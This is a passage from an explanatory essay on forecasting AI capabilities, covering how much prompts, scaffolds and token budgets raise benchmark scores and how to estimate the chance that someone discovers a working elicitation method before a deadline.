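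The gains were small, however. The best method raised coverage at 256 attempts by 0.4 points on one benchmark and 0.2 on another, and didn't raise it on a third. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30. Failing 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 0.3% success rate would fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time.

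*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer case. A model that reads images had to find its way through mazes. The base model failed every one of up to 512 attempts at mazes with at least five steps or two turns. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The base model probably couldn't have shown this ability with just a few more tries.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to do both, though most of the measured gains on mathematics come from greater reliability. The number of attempts the question allows matters more to a forecaster. If a base model can prove a theorem once in 1,000 attempts and a program can check the proofs, the ability is already available to anyone willing to pay for a few thousand attempts. If the question allows only one attempt, the same model will almost certainly fail, and the milestone probably has to wait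 for further training.

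## Measuring how much prompts, tools and scaffolds add

A model that solves a task once in fifty attempts has the ability, but a forecaster still needs to know how much a better setup would raise its score. Published measurements of this gain for a single model range from zero to about 30 percentage points. Much of the variation comes from differences in what each study compared.

### Compute-equivalent gain

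Ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore expressed gains in training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

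1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the enhancement to that model and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and had no such tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so a model without tools would need more than 20 times Toolformer's compute to match it on those tests. This estimate of the gain is only a minimum, because nobody had trained the larger tool-free model that would just equal Toolformer.

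Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, although some methods made each answer 100 times as expensive to produce. The gains were often narrow. For Minerva, the Google system that exceeded the MATH forecasts, they estimated that mathematical training and majority voting had a combined gain of more than 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with more than 6 on two broader science benchmarks.

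These figures are best treated as a record of past gains. Davidson and colleagues took results from other papers rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to report the tests on which it works, which probably pushes the range up. Forecasters also can't add some of these gains to current models' scores. Chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but current reasoning models write out their working without a special prompt, so their starting scores already include that gain.

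### What developers add and what outsiders add

In 2024 METR ran an experiment that separated the developer's contribution from everyone else's. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service and answering difficult questions with a browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

| Setup | Success rate |
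|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's post-training, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after post-training (June 2023 version), basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same June 2023 model, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

Post-training is the training a developer does after a model has learned to predict text, for example to make it follow instructions. It added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR's best scaffold gained from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. That scaffold had extra tools for browsing and editing files. At every step it also generated eight possible actions and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

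Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a scaffold can also hide an ability.

The measured gaps may be too large, because METR picked tasks that it expected to be at the right level for its agents, which exaggerates the differences between them, and it spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without post-training. They may also be too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and skipped some obvious techniques, such as training on human demonstrations. OpenAI had also probably optimised GPT-4 for ordinary tasks like these, so elicitation might have added more on less familiar tasks. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

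The 8 points matter most to a forecaster who starts from a model like the June 2023 version, because that model's score already includes the gain from post-training.

### Apollo's forecasts for January 2026

A year later the gap looked much bigger. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Top scaffolds of the time often used more computation and had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

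Pimpale and colleagues then forecast both kinds of score. They took model ratings from a site where people compare two models' answers, fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, and used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. For January 2026 they predicted 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best one.

| | Forecast for January 2026 | Nearest actual result |
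|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best reported score | 87% | 80.9% |
| Gap (points) | 33 | 4 |

Both actual results are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The 80.9% is Anthropic's own figure (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*) and was also the result in the AI Digest survey. The 76.8% comes from a run by the benchmark's maintainers (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). According to SWE-bench, the maintainers' scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. It runs a ReAct loop, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action.

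The predicted gap did not appear. The forecast was 6 points too high for the best score and 23 points too low for the simple scaffold.

Other comparisons that kept the model the same gave similar results. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified mini-SWE-agent so that the model could write its own tools while it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 74.2% to 77.4%, and three other models gained 3 to 5 points. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 77.8%, 78.2% and 79.0% for Opus 4.5 in three different scaffolds.

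Some of the apparent change may come from a better "simple" scaffold. Apollo's simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages, while mini-SWE-agent allows 250 steps by default. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, even though the scaffold was still a simple loop. Tight limits could have caused part of the 29-point gap Apollo measured.

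Memorisation could also shrink the gap, since a model that has memorised a fix needs little help from a scaffold. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions are in training data.

The most important cause is probably that developers now train models to do what the scaffolds of 2024 did for them. During reinforcement learning on software tasks, one of the Qwen team's models went from an average of 50 turns per task to 130. It had learned to keep working on a problem without a scaffold prompting it to retry. METR saw the same shift in 2024, when most of the improvement came from post-training.

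Pimpale and colleagues expected models with a simple scaffold to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. On 1 September 2026, at least 16 months earlier, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent. The researchers had warned that their method ignored the new reasoning models and might be too conservative.

### Two tests from 2026 that seem to disagree

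METR measures time horizons mostly with its own general-purpose scaffolds. Critics suspected that this understated what models could do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and executes the highest-rated one.

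To see how much the results depended on the choice of tasks, METR recalculated them on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably no better and may have been worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In June 2026 Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reported much larger effects. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 139 of these questions, three times each, in three scaffolds:

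- ReAct, the plain loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which one copy of the model plans, another acts and a third decides whether the answer is good enough.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

On the 86 harder questions, the results were as follows. They leave out runs that failed because of a software fault described below, and the last two columns are in percentage points:

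| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Best minus worst | Gap between the two planning scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

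Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Instead, Opus, the strongest of the Claude models, had the largest gap. On the easier questions, the results for the three Claude models matched the prediction once the faulty runs were removed, with gaps of 25, 13 and 3 points from weakest to strongest.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, including a web search tool and a text editor. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor. Opus's 28-point gain therefore came from something that both planning scaffolds had and ReAct lacked, which could be the search tool as easily as the plan. In the last column of the table, which compares the scaffolds with the same tools, the gap falls from 26 points for Haiku to 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit that pattern,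 though, and with 86 questions a difference of a few points could be chance.

METR also used different tasks, mostly jobs such as software engineering that an agent can do from a command line, which all of METR's scaffolds provide. GAIA questions often depend on finding a web page, so the choice of search tool matters more. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply.

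Reasoning settings probably also contributed. Starace had planned to leave the models' reasoning modes on, but turned them off because the cost was unpredictable. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan restores some of the missing reasoning. With reasoning on, the plain loop might have performed as well as the scaffold, though nobody has tested this.

The software fault caused 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner-actor-rater scaffold to fail, because Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the standard client software could not read. The scaffold beats ReAct by 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers and by 28 if they are left out. If all 43 would have been right, the advantage would be 31 points, so the fault alone leaves a range of 14 to 31.

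METR's scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case it needed more than ReAct, but the measured time horizon barely changed.

The two studies measured different quantities. METR compared each product with a scaffold that already suited the model, since Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Starace reported the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds. That gap can't be negative, and chance alone would usually make it positive. A forecaster who starts from the best score on record needs METR's kind of comparison, because results from the worst scaffolds are already excluded. Starace's kind is useful when the starting score comes from a single study with an ordinary setup.

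### Other evidence on whether the gap is shrinking

On software tasks, scaffolds generally make less difference to stronger models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5 by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified and the weaker Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* shows a similar pattern on two harder benchmarks, each column giving the difference between the best and worst scaffold:

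| Model | SWE-Bench Pro (2 scaffolds) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (4 scaffolds) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.5 points | 14.6 points |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% with a general-purpose scaffold and 53.9% with Claude Code. This fits METR's result.

In one exception, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT-5.4 models scored higher on the benchmark with Codex than with a plain command-line scaffold.

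Strong models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. The Qwen team checked how often models wrote tool requests in the exact format a scaffold required. GPT-5.2 did so 84% of the time with one scaffold and 14% with another. A model that gets the format wrong can't run the command it has chosen, and its score will look like a lack of ability. In another example, given by Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own connection to the model and a standard one. Before paying for an elaborate scaffold, a forecaster should read some failed attempts and look for such errors.

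### Larger token budgets

Anyone with enough money can give a model a bigger token budget without needing a new idea. AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of narrow hacking problems only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance by about 25%. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

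AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, so each additional point takes more tokens than the last. If a model scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 50% with 10 million, it gains about 3 points per doubling. It would need 100 million tokens to reach 60% and, if the pattern held that far, a billion to reach 70%.

Newer models seem to make better use of the extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes tests on seven benchmarks in which newer models gained disproportionately from larger budgets. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), scores at a fixed budget may therefore underestimate capabilities by more as models advance. This is the best evidence that the elicitation gap is not disappearing. Scaffold design seems to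 matter less than it used to for the strongest coding models, but how long a model is allowed to work may now matter more.

Extra tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested budgets of up to 5 million tokens on Cybench, the hacking benchmark from the AI Digest survey. One model, which the paper calls Model E, regularly ran out of tokens, yet larger budgets brought negligible gains. It may have been using the extra tokens without getting closer to a solution. METR's test with 32 million tokens and the early plateau in its 2024 experiment also show that some setups don't benefit from more tokens.

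METR's check for this takes little extra compute because it uses runs that have already finished. For each smaller budget, METR counts every run that had not finished by that point as a failure, then plots the success rate against the budget. If the line is flat at the largest budgets, more tokens probably won't help. If it is still climbing, the recorded score is too low for any question that allows a larger budget.

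New models have contributed much more to progress than bigger token budgets have. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is nearly a sixfold increase, while using ten times as many tokens raised the average by at most 59%.

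### Converting a gap into months

Forecasting questions have deadlines, so it helps to express a gap as time: how long would ordinary progress take to produce the same improvement? The simplest method divides the gap by the monthly rise in scores. It works poorly over long stretches, because scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. Log-odds straighten the curve. For a score s between 0 and 1:

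L(s) = ln[s / (1 − s)]

months = [L(best setup) − L(simple setup)] / r

Here r is the monthly rise in L under the simple setup. In Apollo's comparison, L rises by 1.21, from −0.71 at 33% to 0.50 at 62.2%. The forecasts for simple scaffolds rose from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, which makes r about 0.085. Dividing 1.21 by 0.085 gives 14 months.

The actual lead was no longer than that. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and Xia and colleagues report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent. A simple scaffold with a new model therefore overtook the best scaffold with the old one within 14 months of the old model's release. The lead was probably shorter than 14 months, since the 62.2% result came some time after that release.

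A gain in time horizon can be converted into months of progress by multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. On that estimate, a scaffold that doubles a model's time horizon is equivalent to 4.7 months of progress. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, so the same scaffold would have seemed equivalent to 8 months of progress.

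Compute-equivalent gains convert in a similar way:

months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in training compute)

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a gain of 5 equals 14 months of progress and a gain of 20 equals 26 months. Both figures are too high if algorithms are also improving. For example, if better algorithms make each unit of compute 2.5 times as effective every year, effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a gain of 5 equals only about 8 months.

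All of these conversions can mislead when the gap was measured on an older model. Apollo forecast that the best scaffolds would reach 90% in March 2026 and simple ones 22 months later. Someone who saw a simple-scaffold score in January 2026 and assumed the best scaffolds were 22 months ahead would have been badly wrong, because the gap on the newest model was about 4 points. The gap should be measured on the current model, or at least on one with similar training.

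The formula is also less useful for scores near the top of a benchmark, so it is better to use a harder benchmark. Moving from 96% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified means solving five more problems out of 500, but at Apollo's rate of progress the formula converts this to three and a half months. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so the last few points may reflect flaws in the test or memorised answers more than ability.

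Forecasters can also easily count the same gain twice. Suppose the record on a benchmark rises by 20 points a year, and 5 of those points come from better scaffolds. A forecaster who extends that trend and then adds 5 points for next year's scaffolds has counted the scaffold gains twice. The forecaster should either measure progress across a series of models in one fixed setup and add scaffold gains separately, or extend the trend in the record and add only scaffold gains beyond the usual pace.

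## Estimating whether someone will find the method in time

A better setup changes a forecast only if somebody finds it before the deadline. Contestants took two days to find a prompt for the A::B puzzle. Other methods took many months to find, and some searches found nothing.

### The discovery rate

The discovery rate is the chance per unit of time that someone finds a working method, given that one exists. Call it λ and measure it per month. To get the chance of discovery within T months, split that period into n short intervals. The chance of a discovery in each interval is about λT/n, so the chance that all n intervals pass without one is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT), which gives:

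chance of discovery within T months = 1 − exp(−λT)

At a rate of 0.1 per month, the chance of discovery is 45% within six months and 70% within a year.

If the rate changes over time, λT becomes the sum of the monthly rates. Suppose the rate is normally 0.05 per month, but a prize raises it to 0.5 for one month. Over six months the rates then sum to 0.75 instead of 0.3, and the chance of discovery rises from 26% to 53%.

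The rate of discovery usually falls as a search goes on, because people try the easy ideas first. A forecaster rarely knows at the start whether the method is obvious. Suppose it is equally likely to be obvious, with a rate of 1 per week, or obscure, with a rate of 0.02 per week. The average rate at the start is 0.51 per week. If four weeks pass without a discovery, the chance that the method is obvious drops to about 2% and the average rate to about 0.04, even if people are still searching just as hard. At the start, a forecaster who assumed a constant rate of 0.51 would give a 99% chance of discovery within ten weeks, but the correct chance is 59%.

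### Two programs for solving ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that even children could solve the puzzles but language models couldn't, because the puzzles resist memorisation.

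*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, June 2024) reported solving 50 of 100 public test puzzles with a model OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. Greenblatt began the search when a colleague remarked that he could surely beat the existing record with language models. It took six days and cost around $40,000.

The program works as follows:

1. It shows GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as several kinds of text, including lists of the cells that each shape occupies. The text helps because GPT-4o often misreads the colours in larger grids.
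2. Handwritten examples show the model how to reason about the rule and then write a Python program that applies it.
3. The model writes about 5,000 such programs for each puzzle.
4. The scaffold runs them on the puzzle's example grids and picks the 12 most promising ones that still make mistakes. It shows the model what each one got wrong, and the model writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
5. The programs that get every example right vote on the answer for the new grid. The scaffold submits the three most common answers, as the benchmark's original rules allowed.

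Greenblatt measured how much the parts contributed:

| Setup | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, then corrections | About 8,160 | 50% |

With the best prompt and no corrections, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Greenblatt estimated that this setup would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and that the first prompt would have needed 1.5 million. Six days of work on the method therefore replaced up to a 180-fold increase in sampling. Someone who only sampled more answers from the first prompt would probably have run out of money and concluded that GPT-4o couldn't reach 50%.

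The 50% is less of a record than it first seemed. The best earlier system had scored 34% on a private set of puzzles, but commenters pointed out that it had scored over 50% on the public ones. Greenblatt replied that he would not have claimed a record if he had known this. The public puzzles were also on GitHub, so GPT-4o could have seen them in training. A new leaderboard then tested Greenblatt's program on puzzles that weren't public, and the program ranked first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* gives its score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

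*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes how Berman raised the leaderboard record to 53.6% that December with no more than 500 programs per puzzle. The model corrects programs over several generations, using the best ones from each generation to write the next. Berman's scaffold ranks programs by how many example grids they get completely right, then by how many individual cells. Some prompts combine several programs, so that a program that solves only the third example isn't discarded just because many others solve the first two.

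It is unclear how much the extra generations helped. In a test on 60 puzzles, four generations of 50 programs solved 45 and a single generation of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Berman also used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He had read Greenblatt's post and reused one of its prompts with a few changes, so the first discovery made the second easier. Once one method is public, a forecaster should expect people to find similar ones at a higher rate.

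### The market on GPT-4 and ARC

The title of the Manifold market *Will GPT4/Opus report >50% score on ARC in 2024* set the threshold at more than 50%, but the rules required only a public demonstration of GPT-4 or Claude Opus solving at least half of the questions. Greenblatt had scored exactly 50%. One trader wrote that the market needed one more percentage point, and another asked why it hadn't already resolved "yes".

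Traders argued longer over whether GPT-4o itself had solved the puzzles. One trader would have credited the model if Greenblatt had only converted the grids to text, written detailed prompts and told the model about its mistakes. But his script also chose the best 12 programs and used them to build new prompts, so this trader credited the script. The trader also noted that the leaderboard listed ChatGPT on its own at 9% and the combined system at 42%. Another trader replied that no script could have reached 42% without the model.

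Some people had already bet because the market's creator had said earlier that such programs would count, and others wanted the market cancelled. The creator said that the market would resolve according to the public leaderboard and that the leaderboard accepted combined systems. After this exchange, the price was 28%. That isn't a direct estimate of the discovery rate, since traders also had to allow for the chance that the creator would change the ruling.

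Raising the score from 42% to 50% might not have needed a new idea. At 3 points per doubling of the number of programs, about six times as many would have been enough. But the leaderboard limited spending on model access to $10,000, or $20 for each of its 500 puzzles, so an entrant needed either a more efficient method or a better model.

Berman's 53.6% passed the threshold before the end of the year, but it came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not GPT-4 or Claude Opus, so on a literal reading the market still had no qualifying score. People who want a record tend to move to the best model available, as Berman did, and few go back to find better methods for the old one. The discovery rate for a question that names a model can therefore fall sharply when a successor comes out, while the rate for a question about any AI stays high. New models can also make the method unnecessary. Puter's *GPT-6 Astra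 Review* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark.

### What makes a search faster or slower

Adding people to a search helps most when they try different things. Twenty people searching for a day won't match one person searching for twenty days if all twenty start with the same obvious ideas, or if the best ideas come from studying earlier failures.

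A prize brings in more people and gives them a reason to share results, but a forecaster has to compare its size with the cost of searching. The A::B prize was $10,000, and a contestant could test a prompt for a few dollars. Greenblatt ran his ARC search even though it cost four times as much as that prize and his program wasn't eligible for the main ARC prize, which excluded closed models and capped computation. A forecaster who looked only at the prize money would have missed this search, so forecasters can also check whether a task has become a matter of pride or public argument.

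One well-funded group searching for a method can matter more than many other searchers. After OpenAI announced its o3 model's ARC results in December 2024, Greenblatt reviewed his own predictions and found them slightly too cautious about AI progress. He had lost play money on Manifold because he hadn't expected OpenAI to make a specific effort on ARC. The o3 result came from new training rather than elicitation, but a forecaster can also fail to anticipate who will look for a prompt or scaffold.

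The cost of each attempt limits how many ideas a person can test. Berman had a few thousand dollars in credits from Anthropic, enough for only one fairly large comparison between designs, and worked out the rest of the design by trial and error. Falling prices therefore raise the rate at which people discover methods, even if the model stays the same.

Ease of checking may matter even more. An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so a scaffold can run thousands of programs and discard those that fail the examples, without knowing the final answer. Berman thought this was why the search worked, and doubted that the approach would work on tasks where guesses are hard to verify. If checking a method takes an expert a day of reading the output, people will test far fewer methods.

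People can also narrowly miss a prompt that works. *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition*, from April 2023, asked for the shortest prompt that would make GPT-4 multiply six-digit numbers with more than 75% accuracy. One commenter's prompt seemed to get the right answer, but a shortened version of it failed.

### How long past discoveries took

Past waiting times give a rough starting estimate for the rate. In this table, the wait runs from the release of the model to the first public report of the method:

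| Model | Method | Model released | Method reported | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Chain of thought | May 2020 | January 2022 | 20 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | A::B prompt | March 2024 | April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-4o | Greenblatt's ARC program | May 2024 | June 2024 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-4o | Chess prompt | May 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | Berman's ARC program | October 2024 | December 2024 | 6 weeks |

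The chain-of-thought date is the month Google researchers published the technique. Players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had already got the model to work through arithmetic step by step in the summer of 2020. If their discovery is used as the date instead, the wait was only a couple of months. The publication date is more relevant for most forecasting questions, because a trick that circulates among players doesn't produce a reported benchmark score. The published paper also tested a newer version of GPT-3 with extra training, so the original model might have gained less.

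The time it took to find a working prompt for the A::B puzzle depends on the starting date. Traders on *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* noted that the successful entry used Claude 3 Opus, which was then a month old. But a prompt in the side contest also worked on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which makes the wait more than a year. Nobody was looking during that year because Taelin hadn't yet published the puzzle. The wait was two days from the start of the prize.

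The chess prompt shows how long a simple method can go unnoticed when few people are looking for it. The blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as an older OpenAI model that was unusually good at chess. According to Willison, the two most effective tricks were giving the model three examples and having it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. Neither needed special equipment or much money.

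The five waits add up to about 30 months, so a simple estimate of the discovery rate is 5/30, or 0.17 per month. This implies a 63% chance of discovery within six months, which is almost certainly too high, because the table includes only successful searches and people rarely publicize failed ones.

Failed searches can be added to the estimate like this:

rate = number of discoveries / total time spent searching, including failed searches

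Suppose there were also five searches that each ran for a year without success. The rate would fall to 5/90, or 0.056 per month, and the chance of discovery within six months to 28%. These figures may be too low, because the rate should cover only cases where a method exists, and some of those searches may have failed because the model lacked the ability. The better estimate is 0.17 per month if no method existed in any of the five cases, and 0.056 if one existed in all of them.

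The table also underrepresents long waits. For a model that came out six months ago, every known method took less than six months to find. Some of its abilities may take two years to find, and people may stop using the model before then. A forecaster who collects only recent examples will therefore overestimate how quickly people find methods.

### Searches that found little or nothing

Prediction markets are one of the few places where people describe a search before knowing how it will end. In 2023, people on Manifold bet on whether anyone would find a prompt that let GPT-4 solve easy Sudoku puzzles. *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well*, a market with similar rules, describes the Sudoku market's main condition as allowing a prompt to have introductory text followed by a series of fixed turns, so that a script could run the whole exchange without a person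 steering it. This left many possible prompts to search, because a prompt could take the model through the grid in small steps.

In a later experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro four solved Sudoku puzzles and then asked for the solution to a fifth. Neither model completely solved any of the 3,000 puzzles tested. But all 3,000 used the same kind of prompt, so the experiment tested close to a single idea. The Sudoku market allowed many others, which makes the failures weaker evidence that models couldn't solve Sudoku than their number suggests.

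The *Colossal Cave* market was about a 1976 text adventure. It would resolve "yes" if somebody posted a way of prompting a model to bring back at least five treasures without outside tools or hints about the current state of the game. The price was 49%, but only nine people had traded. With so little money at stake, the price mostly reflected that nobody knew, and few people had a reason to spend days on a prompt.

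In late 2025 the Manifold market *Can LLM generate a Lonpos puzzle solution before the end of 2025* stood at 5%. Lonpos is a puzzle in which pieces made of joined balls have to fit together into a pyramid. Nobody had posted a working prompt in the comments, but the rules made one hard to find. Prompts had to be shorter than 300 words and couldn't ask the model to write a program that tries every arrangement, and the method had to produce at least ten solutions on request. The lack of a working prompt was therefore weak evidence of what the same models could do with a detailed description of the pieces and a Python interpreter.

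Some outcomes require many discoveries. The market *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* would resolve "yes" if, at the end of 2024, a simple reasoning task still defeated every leading model, even with the best prompt anyone could find, of any length the model could read. The price of "yes" was 95%. For the market to resolve "no", people would have needed to find a working prompt for every such task. Even if there were only 50 tasks and each search had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of finding all 50 prompts would be 8%.

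Automated searches are a better source of data on failures, because their designers tend to report every model they tried. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* describes using an optimiser to improve models' forecasting prompts. The optimiser produced statistically significant gains for GPT-4.1-nano, moderate gains for GPT-4.1 and none for DeepSeek-R1. Prompts that worked for one model also seemed to work better for other models from the same company than for competitors' models. Finding a method that works for one model is therefore only partial evidence that a similar method exists for another.

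### Updating after a failed search

A failed search lowers the probability that the ability exists, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Let π be the probability of the ability before the search, and let s be the chance that this search would have found it if it existed. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability after a failed search = π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and a 60% chance that a search would find the ability if it exists. Out of 100 such cases, the ability exists in 50, and the search finds it in 30 of those. The search fails in the other 70 cases, and the ability exists in 20 of them. After a failed search, the probability that the ability exists is therefore 20/70, or about 29%.

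If a second search uses different ideas, has the same 60% chance of success, and also fails, the probability falls from 29% to 14%. But if the second team mostly repeats what the first one did, it might have only a 10% chance of finding an ability that the first team missed. In that case, its failure lowers the probability only to about 26%. Most submissions to the Ancient Greek challenge were similar in this way, so they should count as only a few independent searches.

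The hard part is estimating s. One way is to give the same team tasks for which a working prompt is already known, without showing them the prompt. If they find a method for six out of ten, 60% is a reasonable estimate, though with only ten tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In the example above, that range would put the probability after a failed search anywhere from 43% down to 11%. The test tasks should also be about as hard as the real one, which is difficult to ensure because the methods people already know are probably the easier ones to find.

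The lack of an announced method is much weaker evidence against an ability than a failed search, because nobody may have tried to find one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that anyone has searched seriously and, if the ability exists, a 60% chance that a serious search would succeed and lead to an announcement. The chance that an existing ability would have been announced by now is then only 18%. Putting that into the formula lowers the probability from 50% to 45%. Before treating an ability as unlikely, a forecaster should look for signs of a real search, such as a forum thread full of failed prompts, an unclaimed prize or a paper that lists the scaffolds it tried.

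### Extrapolating from the best prompts tried

A search also shows how close each prompt came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information from a relatively small number of prompts to predict how well the best of a much larger number will work. The aim was to warn developers about rare failures, such as a model giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, before millions of people start using the model. The same calculation can estimate what a longer search would find.

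The method starts with the chance p that a given prompt produces the behaviour in one attempt. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more effective prompt. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the most effective prompts, statistical theory suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

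Here a is negative. The best of n prompts should be close to the level that a share 1/n of prompts exceed. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The probability is then p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues fit the line's coefficients, a and b, to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the small test, then extend the line to predict results for larger n.

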